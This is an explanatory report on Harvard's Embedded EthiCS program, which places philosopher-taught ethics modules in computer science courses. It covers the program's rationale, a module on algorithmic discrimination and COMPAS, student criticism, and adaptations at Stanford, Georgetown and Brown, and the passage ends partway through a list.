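# Harvard's Embedded EthiCS: philosophers teaching ethics inside computer science courses

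## How Harvard's program began and how a module is made

Embedded EthiCS is a Harvard University program that places short ethics lessons inside computer science courses. The computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons founded it in 2017. The "CS" in its name stands for computer science. Philosophers prepare and teach the lessons, which the program calls modules. A module usually fills one or two class meetings, comes with an assignment, and deals with an ethical problem raised by the course's technical material. Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* (2025) describes a module on systems security in which students discussed whether a company may booby-trap its own data with a bug that would destroy an intruder's computer. Other universities have since built programs on the same approach, which is generally called embedded ethics.

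The program grew out of two Harvard electives that already mixed ethics with computer science, "Privacy and Technology" and "Intelligent Systems: Design and Ethical Challenges". Grosz designed the second in 2015 and brought in colleagues from the philosophy department to teach it with her, according to *Embedding ethics in computer science curriculum*, from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS). Both courses stayed small because they depended on discussion. Grosz, Grant and colleagues reported in *Embedded EthiCS* (2018), an early paper on the program, that classes had 24 to 36 students and that each course had drawn 140 to 150 applicants in recent years. The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, reported in 2019 that students in "Intelligent Systems" had pushed for more ethical reasoning in discussions of technology, and that one of them had suggested Grosz contact Simmons.

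Grosz's experience in that classroom shaped the program's design. In one session, the class discussed Facebook's 2014 experiment, in which the company covertly altered news feeds to gauge the effect on users' emotions, and the students were outraged. Two days later, Grosz had them design a recommender system for a fictional clothing manufacturer and asked what information they would need from customers. Grosz recalled in the Harvard Gazette's 2020 article *Trailblazing initiative marries ethics, tech* that no group mentioned the ethics of collecting it. When she taught the course again, only one student had thought about the ethics, and that student felt it "didn't seem relevant".

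These are a teacher's memories of two classes, with nothing to compare them against. They still give some reason to doubt that exposure to ethics is enough, because these students had competed for places in a course on ethics and technology. Grosz and Simmons concluded that the ethical question has to come up while students are doing the technical work.

### The case for modules

The fullest statement of the rationale is *Embedded EthiCS*, a 2019 article by Grosz and her colleagues in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the largest professional society for computing. It calls the method a "distributed pedagogy", which spreads ethics teaching over many courses instead of concentrating it in one. The case can be set out as an argument with four premises.

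1. Most computer science courses contain material that can raise an ethical problem.
2. A separate ethics course gives students the impression that ethics is an afterthought to technical work.
3. Computer science professors are reluctant to teach ethics on their own.
4. Students who reason about ethics repeatedly, in one technical setting after another, will come to do it by habit.

The conclusion is that a department should put ethics into the courses it already has, and that philosophers should teach it there.

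The claim that ethical problems turn up across the field is the easiest of these to check. The pilot courses covered introductory programming, theory, economics, data systems, interface design and artificial intelligence. The ethical topics included fairness in matching mechanisms, privacy in large databases, and robots and work. The program also wrote a module for applied algebra, which Harvard SEAS counts among the less obvious pairings.

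Simmons allowed that stand-alone courses can be great, and worried only that students may take them to mean that ethics begins once the "real" computer science is over. That worry applies to courses that keep ethics away from technical work, but much less to a course like "Intelligent Systems", which mixes the two throughout. The founders, Grosz and Simmons, wrote in a letter to the Crimson, *A Clarification on Embedded EthiCS*, that more courses of that kind would be great but that Harvard did not have the faculty to teach them. Staffing was therefore part of the reason for using modules.

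Grosz said that her faculty colleagues found the subject important but lacked the expertise to teach it. David Parkes, who teaches a course on algorithmic economics, said that without the program he would have struggled to frame the right ethical questions about matching markets and recommender systems. The 2019 article describes a division of labor in which computer scientists contribute their knowledge of what is possible to build, and philosophers their training in evaluating arguments about what people should build.

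The article calls the claim about habit a hypothesis. It concedes that no single module would produce an ethically minded designer, but predicts that modules across a whole degree would have a compounding effect. It also argues that surveys before and after one course could not show this effect, because each intervention is so small, and proposes following students to the end of their degrees and into their careers. In 2020 Jeffrey Behrends, a co-director of the program, was still calling this a "very difficult evaluation problem," and researchers at Toronto and Northeastern later studied parts of it. If the modules do not build the habit, the other premises still support bringing philosophers into computer science courses, but they give little reason to expect that occasional class meetings will change how anyone works.

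### From topic to assignment

The philosopher who works on a module is an advanced doctoral student or a postdoctoral fellow with a strong background in ethics and considerable teaching experience. Before the semester starts, the philosopher and the professor review the course material and pick an issue that arises from it, so the philosopher has time to learn the technical side. Grosz and colleagues found that modules work best on issues that students already care about, such as privacy.

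The philosopher then chooses readings and writes a case study, exercises and an assignment. For a machine learning course in spring 2021, for example, Lyndal Grant assigned only two sections of a long law review article, Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's "Big Data's Disparate Impact" (Grant 2023, *Discrimination*). Students answered questions on the article before class, which let Grant check that they had understood its main distinction. The program publishes records of finished modules so that other universities can reuse them.

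The philosopher leads the class meeting, and the professor takes part. Long discussions are rare in computer science courses, so the program relies on short exercises to get students talking. Grant opened with a puzzle for groups of two or three. Suppose that the age at which people start programming strongly predicts their success as engineers at Google, and that boys on average start earlier than girls. Would it be discriminatory, illegal or unfair for Google to use starting age in hiring?

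Exercises don't always work as planned. In an earlier module for the same course, *Machine Learning, Policing, and Discrimination*, Diana Acosta-Navas (2023) polled students on PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur, and then on a parody of it that predicts white-collar crime. Students were supposed to ask why people might react differently to the two cases, but they had trouble understanding the parody. Acosta-Navas recommended framing it more carefully or replacing it with a realistic case. She also suggested including less philosophy and starting the exercises earlier.

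Another difficulty is that students are used to problem sets with one correct answer, but some ethical problems have several acceptable ones. The philosophers therefore discuss in class why a problem is controversial and work through an example of good reasoning before students try it themselves.

An assignment follows, and the founders wanted it to count toward the course grade, however little. In their experience, a graded assignment and a professor in the room convince students that the module is part of the course and not an optional extra. The philosopher, the regular teaching assistants or the students do the grading, depending on class size. The whole sequence aims to teach students to identify ethical problems in a technology, ideally in advance, to reason about them with concepts from moral philosophy, and to communicate a position effectively.

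Some courses need a different format. CS50, Harvard's large introductory course, is too big for a full-group discussion, so philosophers worked with its staff to add short explanations and reflection questions to the problem sets. One question, about recovering file data, asks students to describe a case where recovery might violate someone's privacy and to explain how to do such work responsibly.

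### Labor and growth

In 2019 the founders estimated that a module took about three hours of the professor's time. One philosopher could handle modules in three or four courses per term by working 14 to 20 hours a week, depending on how much material already existed. Over a 13-week term, that comes to between 45 and 87 hours per module. Computer science professors spend so little time on the modules mainly because the philosopher does the preparation.

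Harvard had trouble finding enough philosophers for the modules. Philosophy departments need their doctoral students to teach philosophy, and the students need that experience, so Harvard began to hire postdoctoral fellows as well. In 2019 the program won a $150,000 grant, which helped pay for two postdoctoral positions in computer science to work with the philosophers on modules. By 2023, according to The Harvard Crimson, the teaching staff consisted of one faculty member and a group of postdoctoral fellows.

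The pilot began in spring 2017 with one doctoral student and four courses. In the following academic year, two doctoral students added ten more courses and repeated three of the original four, which made 14 separate courses over three semesters. Student surveys were favorable enough for the founders to continue. Nine courses had modules in fall 2018. Published counts for spring 2019 differ. The Harvard Crimson reported a dozen courses at the time, while the Harvard Gazette, writing a year and a half later, reported more than 30. The lower figure fits better with the nine courses of the previous semester.

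Recruiting professors has become easier. Matthew Kopec, the program's director, told the Harvard Gazette in 2025 that the founders had to work hard to persuade the first professors to give up class time. He said that after ChatGPT was released, the program received more requests than it could meet.

### One module in full: machine learning and discrimination

During the pilot, Kate Vredenburgh, then a doctoral student in philosophy, created a module on discrimination for Finale Doshi-Velez's course on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs find patterns in past data and use them to predict new cases. One aim of the module was to show students that an accurate algorithm is not necessarily ethical.

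It opens with the question of what discrimination is. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a trait such as race, from disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that doesn't mention the trait still harms one group more than others.

Students then consider a case in which a major retailer uses an algorithm to predict which applicants will succeed in sales jobs. The algorithm recommends fewer African-American applicants than white ones. The retailer has a sound business reason for this procedure, which is also a product of historical injustice.

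Whether the retailer discriminates depends on the theory of discrimination. According to anti-classification theories, it is wrong to sort people by race or another protected trait. An algorithm that never uses race would seem acceptable, and a correction that gave black applicants extra points would itself be suspect. According to anti-subordination theories, practices are wrong when they keep a disadvantaged group in a lower position. The business reason then matters less, and fairness may require a correction that takes race into account.

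The class next applied this distinction to a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups because about the same share of black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed both findings on the same records, which covered 6,150 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida.

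The reason that both could be correct is mathematical, and the module gave students a proof to think about. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions that a fair risk score might have to meet:

- Calibration: of the people with a score of 30%, about 30% reoffend, whichever group they belong to.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
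- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting all three approximately requires data close to one of those two situations. The result holds for human judges as well as algorithms.

Chouldechova's version concerns a plain high-risk or low-risk label, and a single formula contains it. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends. Precision is the share of people with a high-risk label who do reoffend. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders who get the label, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who get it. Then:

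FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

The formula follows from counting. The reoffenders the tool correctly flags make up p × TPR of the group. Precision determines how many false positives there are for each of them. Dividing the false positives by the share of people who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ.

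A made-up example, from neither paper, shows by how much. Two groups of 1,000 people reoffend at rates of 50% and 20%, and a tool has a precision and a true positive rate of 0.8 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

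Someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get the high-risk label as a person in group B who will not. To lower group A's false positive rate to 5% with precision still at 80%, the tool would have to catch only 20% of that group's reoffenders. To reach 5% while still catching 80% of them, it would need a precision of about 94% in group A, and the same label would then indicate a different chance of reoffending in each group.

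In the Broward County data, the reoffending rates were closer together, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and the true positive rate were the same for both groups, that difference alone would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

None of this settles which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one. The two theories of discrimination can help with the choice, though they correspond only loosely to the conditions. Someone who objects to classification by race can defend equal precision, because it means that people with the same label carry the same risk, and will oppose separate cutoffs for each race. Those who object to subordination will instead ask which group bears the false alarms.

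The reoffending rates are also questionable, because the data record arrests, not crimes. Acosta-Navas's version of the module discussed this problem using a study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who ran PredPol's algorithm on drug arrests in Oakland. The algorithm would have repeatedly sent police to low-income, mostly black and Latino neighborhoods, although survey data suggested that drug use was evenly spread across the city.

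For the assignment, students played software engineers at the Department of Labor. They had to design an algorithm for fair hiring that would reduce disparate impact and produce good labor market outcomes, and then defend their design.

Later philosophers rebuilt the module for the same course. Grant kept the legal distinction and spent more time on how an accurate prediction can still be unfair. For instance, a recruiting tool may correctly predict that minority employees will perform worse at a firm when the cause is the firm's own hostility toward them. Pope (2024), in *Bias in Machine Learning Design*, changed the topic to the design of the systems.

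In the pilot's module on "fake news", for a course on networks, the philosopher taught students the difference between hard and soft censorship, John Stuart Mill's arguments against censorship, and a *New York Times* editorial's argument that Facebook must suppress false stories because they interfere with democratic government. Students then wrote a short essay that identified a strategy for suppressing such stories and argued whether Facebook was obligated to adopt it.

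## How Harvard students and staff have judged the program

After each session of the pilot, the program's staff gave students a short survey. In every course, more than 80% of students agreed that the session was interesting, and in five courses more than 90% did, according to the 2019 article *Embedded EthiCS*. In all but two courses, more than 80% also said they would be interested in learning more about ethics in later computer science courses. A quarter of the students added comments, most of them enthusiastic. The critical ones mainly concerned particular sessions. Some students wanted more depth or breadth, others wanted more background, and one pointed out that two courses overlapped. Professors said informally that they had learned from the modules and found them only a modest burden.

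A survey like this measures satisfaction, which was useful to know during a pilot because the professors had given up class time and could have taken it back if students had disliked the sessions. But a student can enjoy a discussion of privacy and still forget about privacy when designing a database. To find out whether the modules improved students' reasoning, the staff would have had to give them a new problem to analyze and compare their answers with those of students who had no module. Conduct is harder to measure, since someone would have to look at what the students later built. The survey also probably missed students who had skipped the class session, since it was given afterward.

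### The CS 51 lecture

The Harvard Crimson published a much less favorable account in April 2023, Lattman's *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?* It described a module in CS 51, an introductory course on program design that the reporter was taking. About 50 of the nearly 200 enrolled students came. Attendance was expected but not mandatory, and the lecture fell two days after the midterm. Lattman gives no figure for an ordinary CS 51 lecture, so the low turnout may have had little to do with ethics. It still affects how to read surveys of students who attended. If 80% of those 50 students had liked the session, that would have been 40 people, or about a fifth of the course.

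Megan Entwistle, who wrote the module, also published a record of it. Entwistle (2024), in *Moral Responsibility and Social Networks*, lays out three versions of a principle of moral responsibility, each broader than the last:

1. People are responsible for a bad outcome only if they caused it. The test case is Alice, who sells rat poison to Zebulon, who feeds it to his neighbor's dog. This version cannot hold Alice responsible.
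2. People are also responsible if they acted in a way that would foreseeably lead others to cause the outcome. Here the class discussed a Facebook tool that let advertisers hide housing ads from people of a particular race, gender or religion.
3. People are also responsible if they allowed others to do something that would foreseeably end badly. The example was vaccine misinformation that Robert Kennedy Jr. posted on Facebook in 2021.

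The class then turned from blame for past harm to responsibility for future designs. Students considered whether Amazon's employees should have anticipated the bias in a hiring tool the company built in 2015, which favored white male applicants because of its training data. Lattman didn't feel qualified to say. For the assignment, students wrote a short essay on what a software engineer should do after foreseeing that a design choice would cause harm.

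Lattman answered that the engineer should not make that choice, and thought any decent person would say the same. The lecture had left open the practical questions of how to foresee the harm and whether an engineer should refuse, protest or quit if a product manager insisted on the harmful design.

The two accounts disagree about how the module went. Entwistle called the student response "overwhelmingly positive" and wrote that students left with concepts they could apply to their own experience. Each account is one person's impression of the class. Both point to the same weakness, since Entwistle advised future teachers to simplify the part on past harm and leave more time for foreseeability. That would help with Lattman's first question but not much with the second.

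### Other complaints, and the replies

Lattman quoted four other students, two of whom had held posts at the Crimson. Wang quoted several more in *Beyond Embedding Ethics*, an October 2023 column in the same newspaper. The two student journalists interviewed students they happened to reach rather than a sample, so the interviews can't support the claim, printed under Lattman's headline, that few students take the program seriously, but they show how a module can go wrong.

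Naomi Bashkansky, a computer science student involved in the Harvard AI Safety Team, said that the lecturers underestimated their audience and that students usually already knew the right answer. The rat poison exercise is a small piece of evidence against this. In the first poll most students blamed Zebulon alone, but after group discussion more of them thought that Alice might be complicit. A pilot module on interactive systems went further by presenting a case in which doing the right thing required a sacrifice. Students imagined that they were developers deciding whether to redesign their company's website for people with disabilities, even if they had to do the work in their own time. They could all agree that the redesign would be good and still disagree about whether the developers were obligated to do it. The module taught the distinction between what morality requires and what is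 admirable but optional.

Lattman's deeper objection was that people can recognize an ethical problem and go ahead anyway. As a Harvard student, Mark Zuckerberg built a site on which students ranked one another's looks, even though, as he later wrote, parts of it had seemed "a little sketchy" to him. Grosz and Simmons designed the program for students who forget about ethics during technical work. A module could help those students remember and still do nothing for someone who already sees the problem and proceeds.

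Alexander Pedersen, another computer science student, called his first module really good and the later ones "almost, funny-bad". He thought many of the philosophers didn't understand the technical material. From his machine learning course he remembered a philosophical concept and a flow chart, but he had wanted to discuss how biased data affect a system's predictions. Acosta-Navas's module on predictive policing, also for a machine learning course, dealt with that problem, so the modules seem to have varied a good deal.

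Salil Vadhan, who taught the algorithms course CS 120, was more favorable. His module came with a homework problem in which students modeled conceptions of fairness mathematically, and he thought most students welcomed a break from purely technical work. Amy Zhou said the modules had made her think about the world in different ways, though she found that philosophy can be hard to translate into programming. Annabel Lowe, who was taking CS 51, liked seeing a real-world application in a department she considered mostly theoretical.

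Several of Wang's interviewees felt their courses treated ethics as secondary. Swati Goel skipped the module while taking CS 121, Harvard's introduction to theoretical computer science. The assignment wasn't graded, and she said she and many classmates had no incentive to do it. Conan Lu said nobody ever graded his essay for CS 51. Entwistle's record describes peer grading in which each student received three essays, restated their main claims and scored them with a rubric. If Lu took the course in the semester the record covers, either the peer grading broke down or he didn't count it as grading.

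A course that gave no credit for the assignment went against the founders' advice, but credit alone may not be enough. Students who see no value in an ethics exercise tend to write what the rubric rewards without engaging with the question, according to Aadarsh Padiyath's review of student attitudes toward ethics teaching, cited in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026).

Matthew Kopec, the program's director, largely accepted the criticism. He told Wang that the philosophers need the professors' help to fit ethics smoothly into a course, and that professors "just have limited time". Teresa Lu-Romeo, a student, also attributed her good experiences to the goodwill of particular professors. Kopec said that two faculty posts for teaching interdisciplinary courses on computing ethics, one in computer science and one in philosophy, would solve many of the problems.

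Grosz and Simmons had pointed to the same faculty shortage in their 2019 letter, and Harvard still hadn't fixed it four years later. The shortage is a reasonable defense of modules as the best the program could offer with its staff, but it isn't evidence that a module teaches as much as a full course would.

In reply, Simmons told Lattman that feedback had been extremely positive, that she expected repeated modules to have an effect, and that the real test would be the work of Harvard students once they were in industry. That is the right test for a program that aims to change how engineers work. But most undergraduates from the 2017 pilot would have graduated by about 2020, and Simmons cited no information about them. Kopec had earlier worked on a study at Northeastern University that looked for effects much sooner.

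### Asking what needs to change

Lattman's question about the insistent product manager resembles a general criticism of embedded ethics by the philosophers Avigail Ferdman of the Technion in Israel and Emanuele Ratti of the University of Bristol. In *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students* (2024), they argue that these programs have not made clear what they are supposed to teach. A module might introduce concepts, get students to reflect on professional duties, or train a skill, and each goal calls for different teaching. They also argue that modules often confuse how an individual engineer should act with how a society should arrange its institutions.

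Ferdman and Ratti's own proposal, like Harvard's, is based on habit. They think that students learn to notice ethical problems the same way they learn to program, by practicing. They doubt that a few class meetings can produce a lasting virtue, so they set a smaller goal, an "educated way of seeing" technical systems. They want students to be able to examine both the moral questions a system raises, about the conduct of individuals, and the political ones, about institutions, power and what to do when people disagree.

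They illustrate the difference with self-driving cars. Suppose a car's software is worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin. Engineers can use their limited training resources to fix this, or to reduce accidents overall and leave those pedestrians at greater risk. The moral part of the module is choosing between these options and defending the choice. The political part is about what entitles engineers to make such a decision for everyone on the road. Students might consider a panel of experts, a democratic vote, or letting passengers and pedestrians set some of the parameters. They would also learn that a driving rule that looks harmless in one car can repeatedly disadvantage the same group once every car follows it, even if no individual engineer did anything wrong.

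Ferdman and Ratti therefore want students in some modules to consider "what needs to change?" instead of "what would you do?" The CS 51 essay was only about what the individual engineer should do. In a shorter piece for the European Society for Engineering Education, Ratti and Ferdman observe that employees may recognize a duty but be unable to act on it because of how their company works, and that students who expect this may feel powerless. The piece mentions steps such as raising concerns with an employer, refusing to work for bad actors, and acting together with colleagues. This approach comes closer to answering Lattman than the lecture did, and Padiyath's review lends it some support, having found that students resist scenarios in which they seem to have little power to act.

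The criticism applies less to some Harvard modules than to others. The pilot's "fake news" module was already about what a company owes to a democracy. Ferdman and Ratti acknowledge that their proposal has a drawback, because political questions are harder to connect to a course's technical content. Someone like Pedersen could easily see a session on the legitimate authority of engineers as one more lecture unrelated to the class. Ferdman and Ratti suggest linking modules to stand-alone courses on social and political structures, but Harvard would need more faculty to teach those courses. Nobody has yet tested the framework, and Ferdman and Ratti leave open how to measure what students learn from it.

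### CS50 and the demand for AI modules

The program kept growing despite the complaints. It now typically runs modules in 24 courses a year, according to *Philosophers and Embedded Ethics* (Basl, Creel and colleagues, 2025), an article by members of the Harvard and Northeastern teams. It has recently employed a permanent director and up to four full-time postdoctoral fellows.

The program's approach to CS50 has changed. In spring 2022, William Cochran taught several very short sessions during class and a longer one near the end of the course. *Cultivating Moral Imagination with Value Sensitive Design* (Cochran, 2023) explains that CS50 students learn to judge code by its correctness, design and style. Cochran added ethics as a fourth standard in the first week.

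A later session used a choice between two data structures, or ways of storing information in a program. A voice assistant often fails to recognize its wake word when users have an accent, and it sometimes switches on by accident. To find out why, the company plans to record short clips of speech and have people review them. It could store the clips in a linked list, a simple chain of items that is quick to build, or in a trie, a branching structure that takes longer to build but makes the app faster.

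In the notes, Cochran favors the trie on privacy, because it splits speech into syllables while the linked list keeps whole phrases. But the trie takes longer to develop, so people with accents wait longer for a device that works. Students first chose a structure on technical grounds, then discussed whether privacy and access changed their minds. The exercise has no obvious answer, and it ties ethics to a decision that programmers make in practice. However, the trie protects privacy less than the exercise suggests, because anyone with access to it can follow its branches and put the phrases back together.

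For their final projects, students had to identify the people their program would affect, including people who never used it directly, and explain how its effects might change as it spread. In the feedback survey, they responded well to the group work and the idea of indirect effects, but Cochran noted that the whiteboard activity took a lot of time to prepare.

By 2025 the ethics material was in the problem sets, one of which had students build a website that included a short text on accessibility under the Americans with Disabilities Act. David Malan, who teaches the course, told the Harvard Gazette that graduates may get instructions from a manager and not feel able to question them, so he wanted students to think about such situations well in advance. Lattman worried about the same situation. Questions in a problem set also reach students who would have skipped a lecture, but students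 discuss the material less. Kopec thinks it is valuable for students to hear classmates defend different values, which he says is unusual in a computer science classroom.

Many of the newer modules deal with AI. In a course on planning and learning methods, Michael Pope used a 2023 crash in San Francisco, in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car. The self-driving car then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. Students discussed how to design for collisions that a car can't avoid. In other courses they debated the responsibilities of companies that make chatbots, the effects of robots on jobs, and whether the technology behind deepfakes could also help verify real images. Huzeyfe Demirtas, a postdoctoral fellow in the program, said many students are excited by the philosophy, but he still hears some say "I'm just coding".

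Since the release of ChatGPT, professors have requested more modules than the program can provide. At the founders' rate of three or four courses per philosopher each term, four postdoctoral fellows could cover 24 to 32 courses a year, so the present 24 is already close to the maximum. The requests are good evidence that professors find the modules worth their class time, but weak evidence of what students learn. The excess demand may also allow the program to ask professors for a graded assignment in return for a module.

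### The missing theory courses

Ryan Dougherty of the US Military Academy at West Point used Harvard's public repository to count modules from spring 2017 to fall 2023 by the main subfield of the host course. Dougherty found at least one in every major undergraduate subfield except theory of computation, which studies abstract models of computers and the limits of what they can compute. If the count is right, Harvard has never tested the founders' premise that most courses contain material for an ethical problem in the subfield where such material is hardest to find.

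Other sources conflict with this count. The 2019 article mentions two new modules in theoretical computer science in fall 2018, and the Harvard Gazette wrote that the program's courses extended to "graduate-level theory". Vadhan described a module in CS 120, which Harvard lists as an introductory course in theoretical computer science. Wade (2023) drafted a module for an algorithms course that covers intractable problems in *Repository Entry for CS 124*, though the entry is labeled "under development".

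Definitions probably explain part of the disagreement. Dougherty counts a course as theory of computation only if much of it concerns automata, formal languages, computability or complexity, and puts courses on algorithms and cryptography elsewhere. That could exclude both CS 120 and CS 124. Definitions are less likely to explain Goel's account of a module in CS 121, because that course is Harvard's introduction to theoretical computer science. The repository may be incomplete, in which case the count leaves out modules that the program taught but didn't publish.

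Dougherty also argues that theory courses offer good material for ethics. One example is Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given non-trivial property. After proving it, an instructor could spend 10 to 15 minutes asking students which companies advertise guarantees that the theorem rules out. The example works well for tools that claim to verify any software, but less well for content moderation, which Dougherty also mentions, because moderation filters judge posts rather than the behavior of programs. The theorem also does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe.

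Dougherty also suggests that students add a short comment to an ordinary exercise on reductions, the standard technique of transforming one problem into another. The comment would name a real system that relies on a reduction and one thing that the reduction leaves out. For example, a company that automates hiring in effect treats it as a problem of sorting applicants into classes, which may leave out something about the applicants. The exercise needs no class time and no philosopher, so a program that is short of staff could still use it.

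## How Stanford and other universities adapted the model

Stanford launched its own program in October 2020 in collaboration with the Harvard team. The computer science department runs it with the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society and the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The political scientist Rob Reich and the computer scientist Mehran Sahami lead it. Stanford HAI's *Building an Ethical Computational Mindset* (2020) announced the program under Harvard's name, Embedded EthiCS, but Stanford now calls it Embedded Ethics.

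Harvard adds modules to courses at every level of the degree, wherever professors want them. Stanford concentrated on the core undergraduate courses, because Reich and Sahami wanted ethics to be "inescapable" for computer science majors. Stanford planned to start with one course in fall 2020 and add two more in each of the next two quarters. According to the Stanford program's page, postdoctoral fellows at the McCoy Center write and teach the modules with professors and graduate students.

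The first fellow, Kathleen Creel, had degrees in both computer science and philosophy and had worked as a software engineer on a satellite project. Few philosophers have that background, and it would have helped address some Harvard students' complaint that their lecturers didn't understand the technical material. In about two years she worked with professors on nine courses, according to Stanford Engineering's *A new program at Stanford is embedding ethics into computer science*. She also tried to spread ethics teaching across the whole term, sometimes in segments of only one to five minutes.

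Stanford also offered more than Harvard to students who wanted to study ethics further. It had taught computer ethics since 1989, and Reich, Sahami and the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein had started a course on ethics and technology three years before the launch. Harvard had too few faculty to teach such courses.

Stanford's focus on core courses makes it a good place to test the habituation hypothesis. A student who took the three introductory programming courses, probability and algorithms could encounter ethics material in all five, but Stanford does not appear to have published any study of how the modules affect students. The public evidence consists of remarks by people involved, such as Creel's impression that students were eager to learn how to discuss ethical dilemmas.

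### Two Stanford modules

CS 107 teaches how computers execute programs. Creel and the lecturer, Nick Troccoli, revised a classic assignment on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its code. Students played security researchers hired by a bank to find out how a data breach happened. They also had to figure out how someone could combine the stolen data with public information to discover customers' secrets.

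Deleting names often isn't enough to prevent this. If a stolen record contains a birth date and a postal code, a public register with the same details may supply the name. Creel explained the problem to the class and introduced several models of privacy, including differential privacy, which has an exact definition. Let M be a procedure that answers questions about a database and adds random noise to its answers. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers:

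Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one customer's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most about 1.11. Someone who sees the answer therefore learns very little about that customer. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, which makes the answers less useful.

At the end, students recommended ways to anonymize or obscure the bank's data further. The assignment assumes that the bank should protect its customers, so most of the work is technical. The harder ethical question is how much accuracy the bank should give up for privacy.

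In the module for CS 161, the algorithms course, Creel and the professor, Aviad Rubinstein, had students write an algorithm to place a large distributor's warehouses. The locations determine which customers get their orders in one day and which in two. An algorithm that considers only existing demand and efficient driving routes excludes historically redlined Black neighborhoods, where lenders once refused to give mortgages, from one-day delivery.

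A made-up example shows how this can happen without any data on race. Three neighborhoods lie along a road at kilometers 0, 10 and 40, and place 100, 100 and 20 orders a day. The company can build one warehouse, and one-day delivery reaches 25 kilometers. The site with the lowest total distance to all orders is kilometer 10, at 1,600 kilometers a day, but the third neighborhood is then 30 kilometers away and has to wait two days. Among sites that give all three neighborhoods one-day delivery, kilometer 15 has the lowest total, at 2,500 kilometers, which is 56% more.

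Students then designed a second algorithm that balanced even coverage against cost, and wrote about what equity and inclusion meant to them. Creel wanted them to see that choosing an algorithm is both a moral and a technical choice. The assignment makes that point well, but it also specifies which problem to fix. In the pilot's hiring module at Harvard, students also had to defend their design. Students here could similarly argue whether the company is obligated to pay the extra 56%.

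Creel said students also wanted help with "building the moral courage to figure out how to say no" to a superior. The 2020 announcement had promised modules on the conflict between an engineer's duties to a company and duties as a moral agent, but neither of these two assignments deals with that conflict.

### Designers at Georgetown, undergraduates at Brown

At Georgetown University, philosophers and designers from the university's Ethics Lab work on the modules together. They plan discussions and creative exercises with the professor, then run them in class. Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Embedded Ethics Program* lists seven computer science courses, including algorithms, data privacy and introductory Python, and 23 courses in other subjects, such as environmental chemistry and religion.

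The page gives no evaluation, so the program can be compared with Harvard's only by how it is set up. Designers could be useful because exercises are hard to get right, as Acosta-Navas found when Harvard students didn't understand the parody of PredPol. Georgetown also keeps trained philosophers in the classroom. But it has to pay and coordinate another profession. A lab that serves the whole university also has less time for computer science, and students may get too few modules to form a habit.

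Brown University departed further from Harvard's model by giving much of the work to undergraduates. *A New Model for Weaving Responsible Computing Into Courses* (Cohen, Precel and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year, when student assistants helped add material to 13 courses. A professor could request two assistants, each paid for six to eight hours a week. Some professors had ideas for the assistants to carry out, while others let the assistants come up with their own. Brown called the subject "socially responsible computing" and included accessibility and testing for harm, partly because its professors associated "ethics" with philosophy and felt unqualified to teach it.

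The assistants put the material into the technical assignments. In the user interface course, for instance, students chose a set of ethical values and designed one interface that respected them and another that worked against them. The deep learning course included a lab on reducing gender bias in language models. In the security course, every homework came with one to five articles and a few questions about them.

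Brown's undergraduate assistants cost less than postdoctoral fellows, and every university has undergraduates. They know the assignments as students and hear which ones classmates complain about. But two assistants work 156 to 208 hours on a course over a 13-week term, compared with 45 to 87 hours for a Harvard module. The extra time lets Brown's students encounter ethics several times in the same course.

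Brown lost the expertise that philosophers could have provided. Professors expected the assistants to lead on content, but the assistants wanted more training. Each side hoped the other would supply ideas, so several courses ended up with the same articles on algorithmic bias or the same professional code of ethics. One student said, "I don't know enough about ethics to criticize a code of ethics."

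Students also took the material less seriously when it appeared only in homework. One said that ethics problems were "all jokes" outside class, but that people paid attention when a professor raised one in a lecture. The founders of Harvard's program had also wanted the professor in the room.

These findings come from focus groups with 12 students and 11 assistants, along with interviews and a survey of 12 professors. Most of the students had volunteered because they were interested in the program, and the three student researchers were assistants in it. This probably biased the findings in the program's favor, so the criticisms are more credible than the praise.

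In the second year of its program, Brown hired a doctoral student in modern culture and media for four hours a week to advise on content, and a specialist from the university's teaching center began training the assistants. These changes moved Brown partway back toward Harvard's reliance on experts, though it still didn't have philosophers teach the class. The team also concluded that Brown needed a stand-alone course, because basic theories from ethics and social science didn't fit into technical assignments.

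### How closely to join the two subjects

Who teaches a module doesn't determine how well the ethics fits the computer science. Goetze (2023), in *Integrating Ethics into Computer Science Education*, separates three degrees of integration, using definitions that Patricia Rosenfield developed for health research:

- Multidisciplinary: each discipline works on a common problem separately, in parallel or in turn.
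- Interdisciplinary: the disciplines work on the problem together, but each keeps its own concepts and methods.
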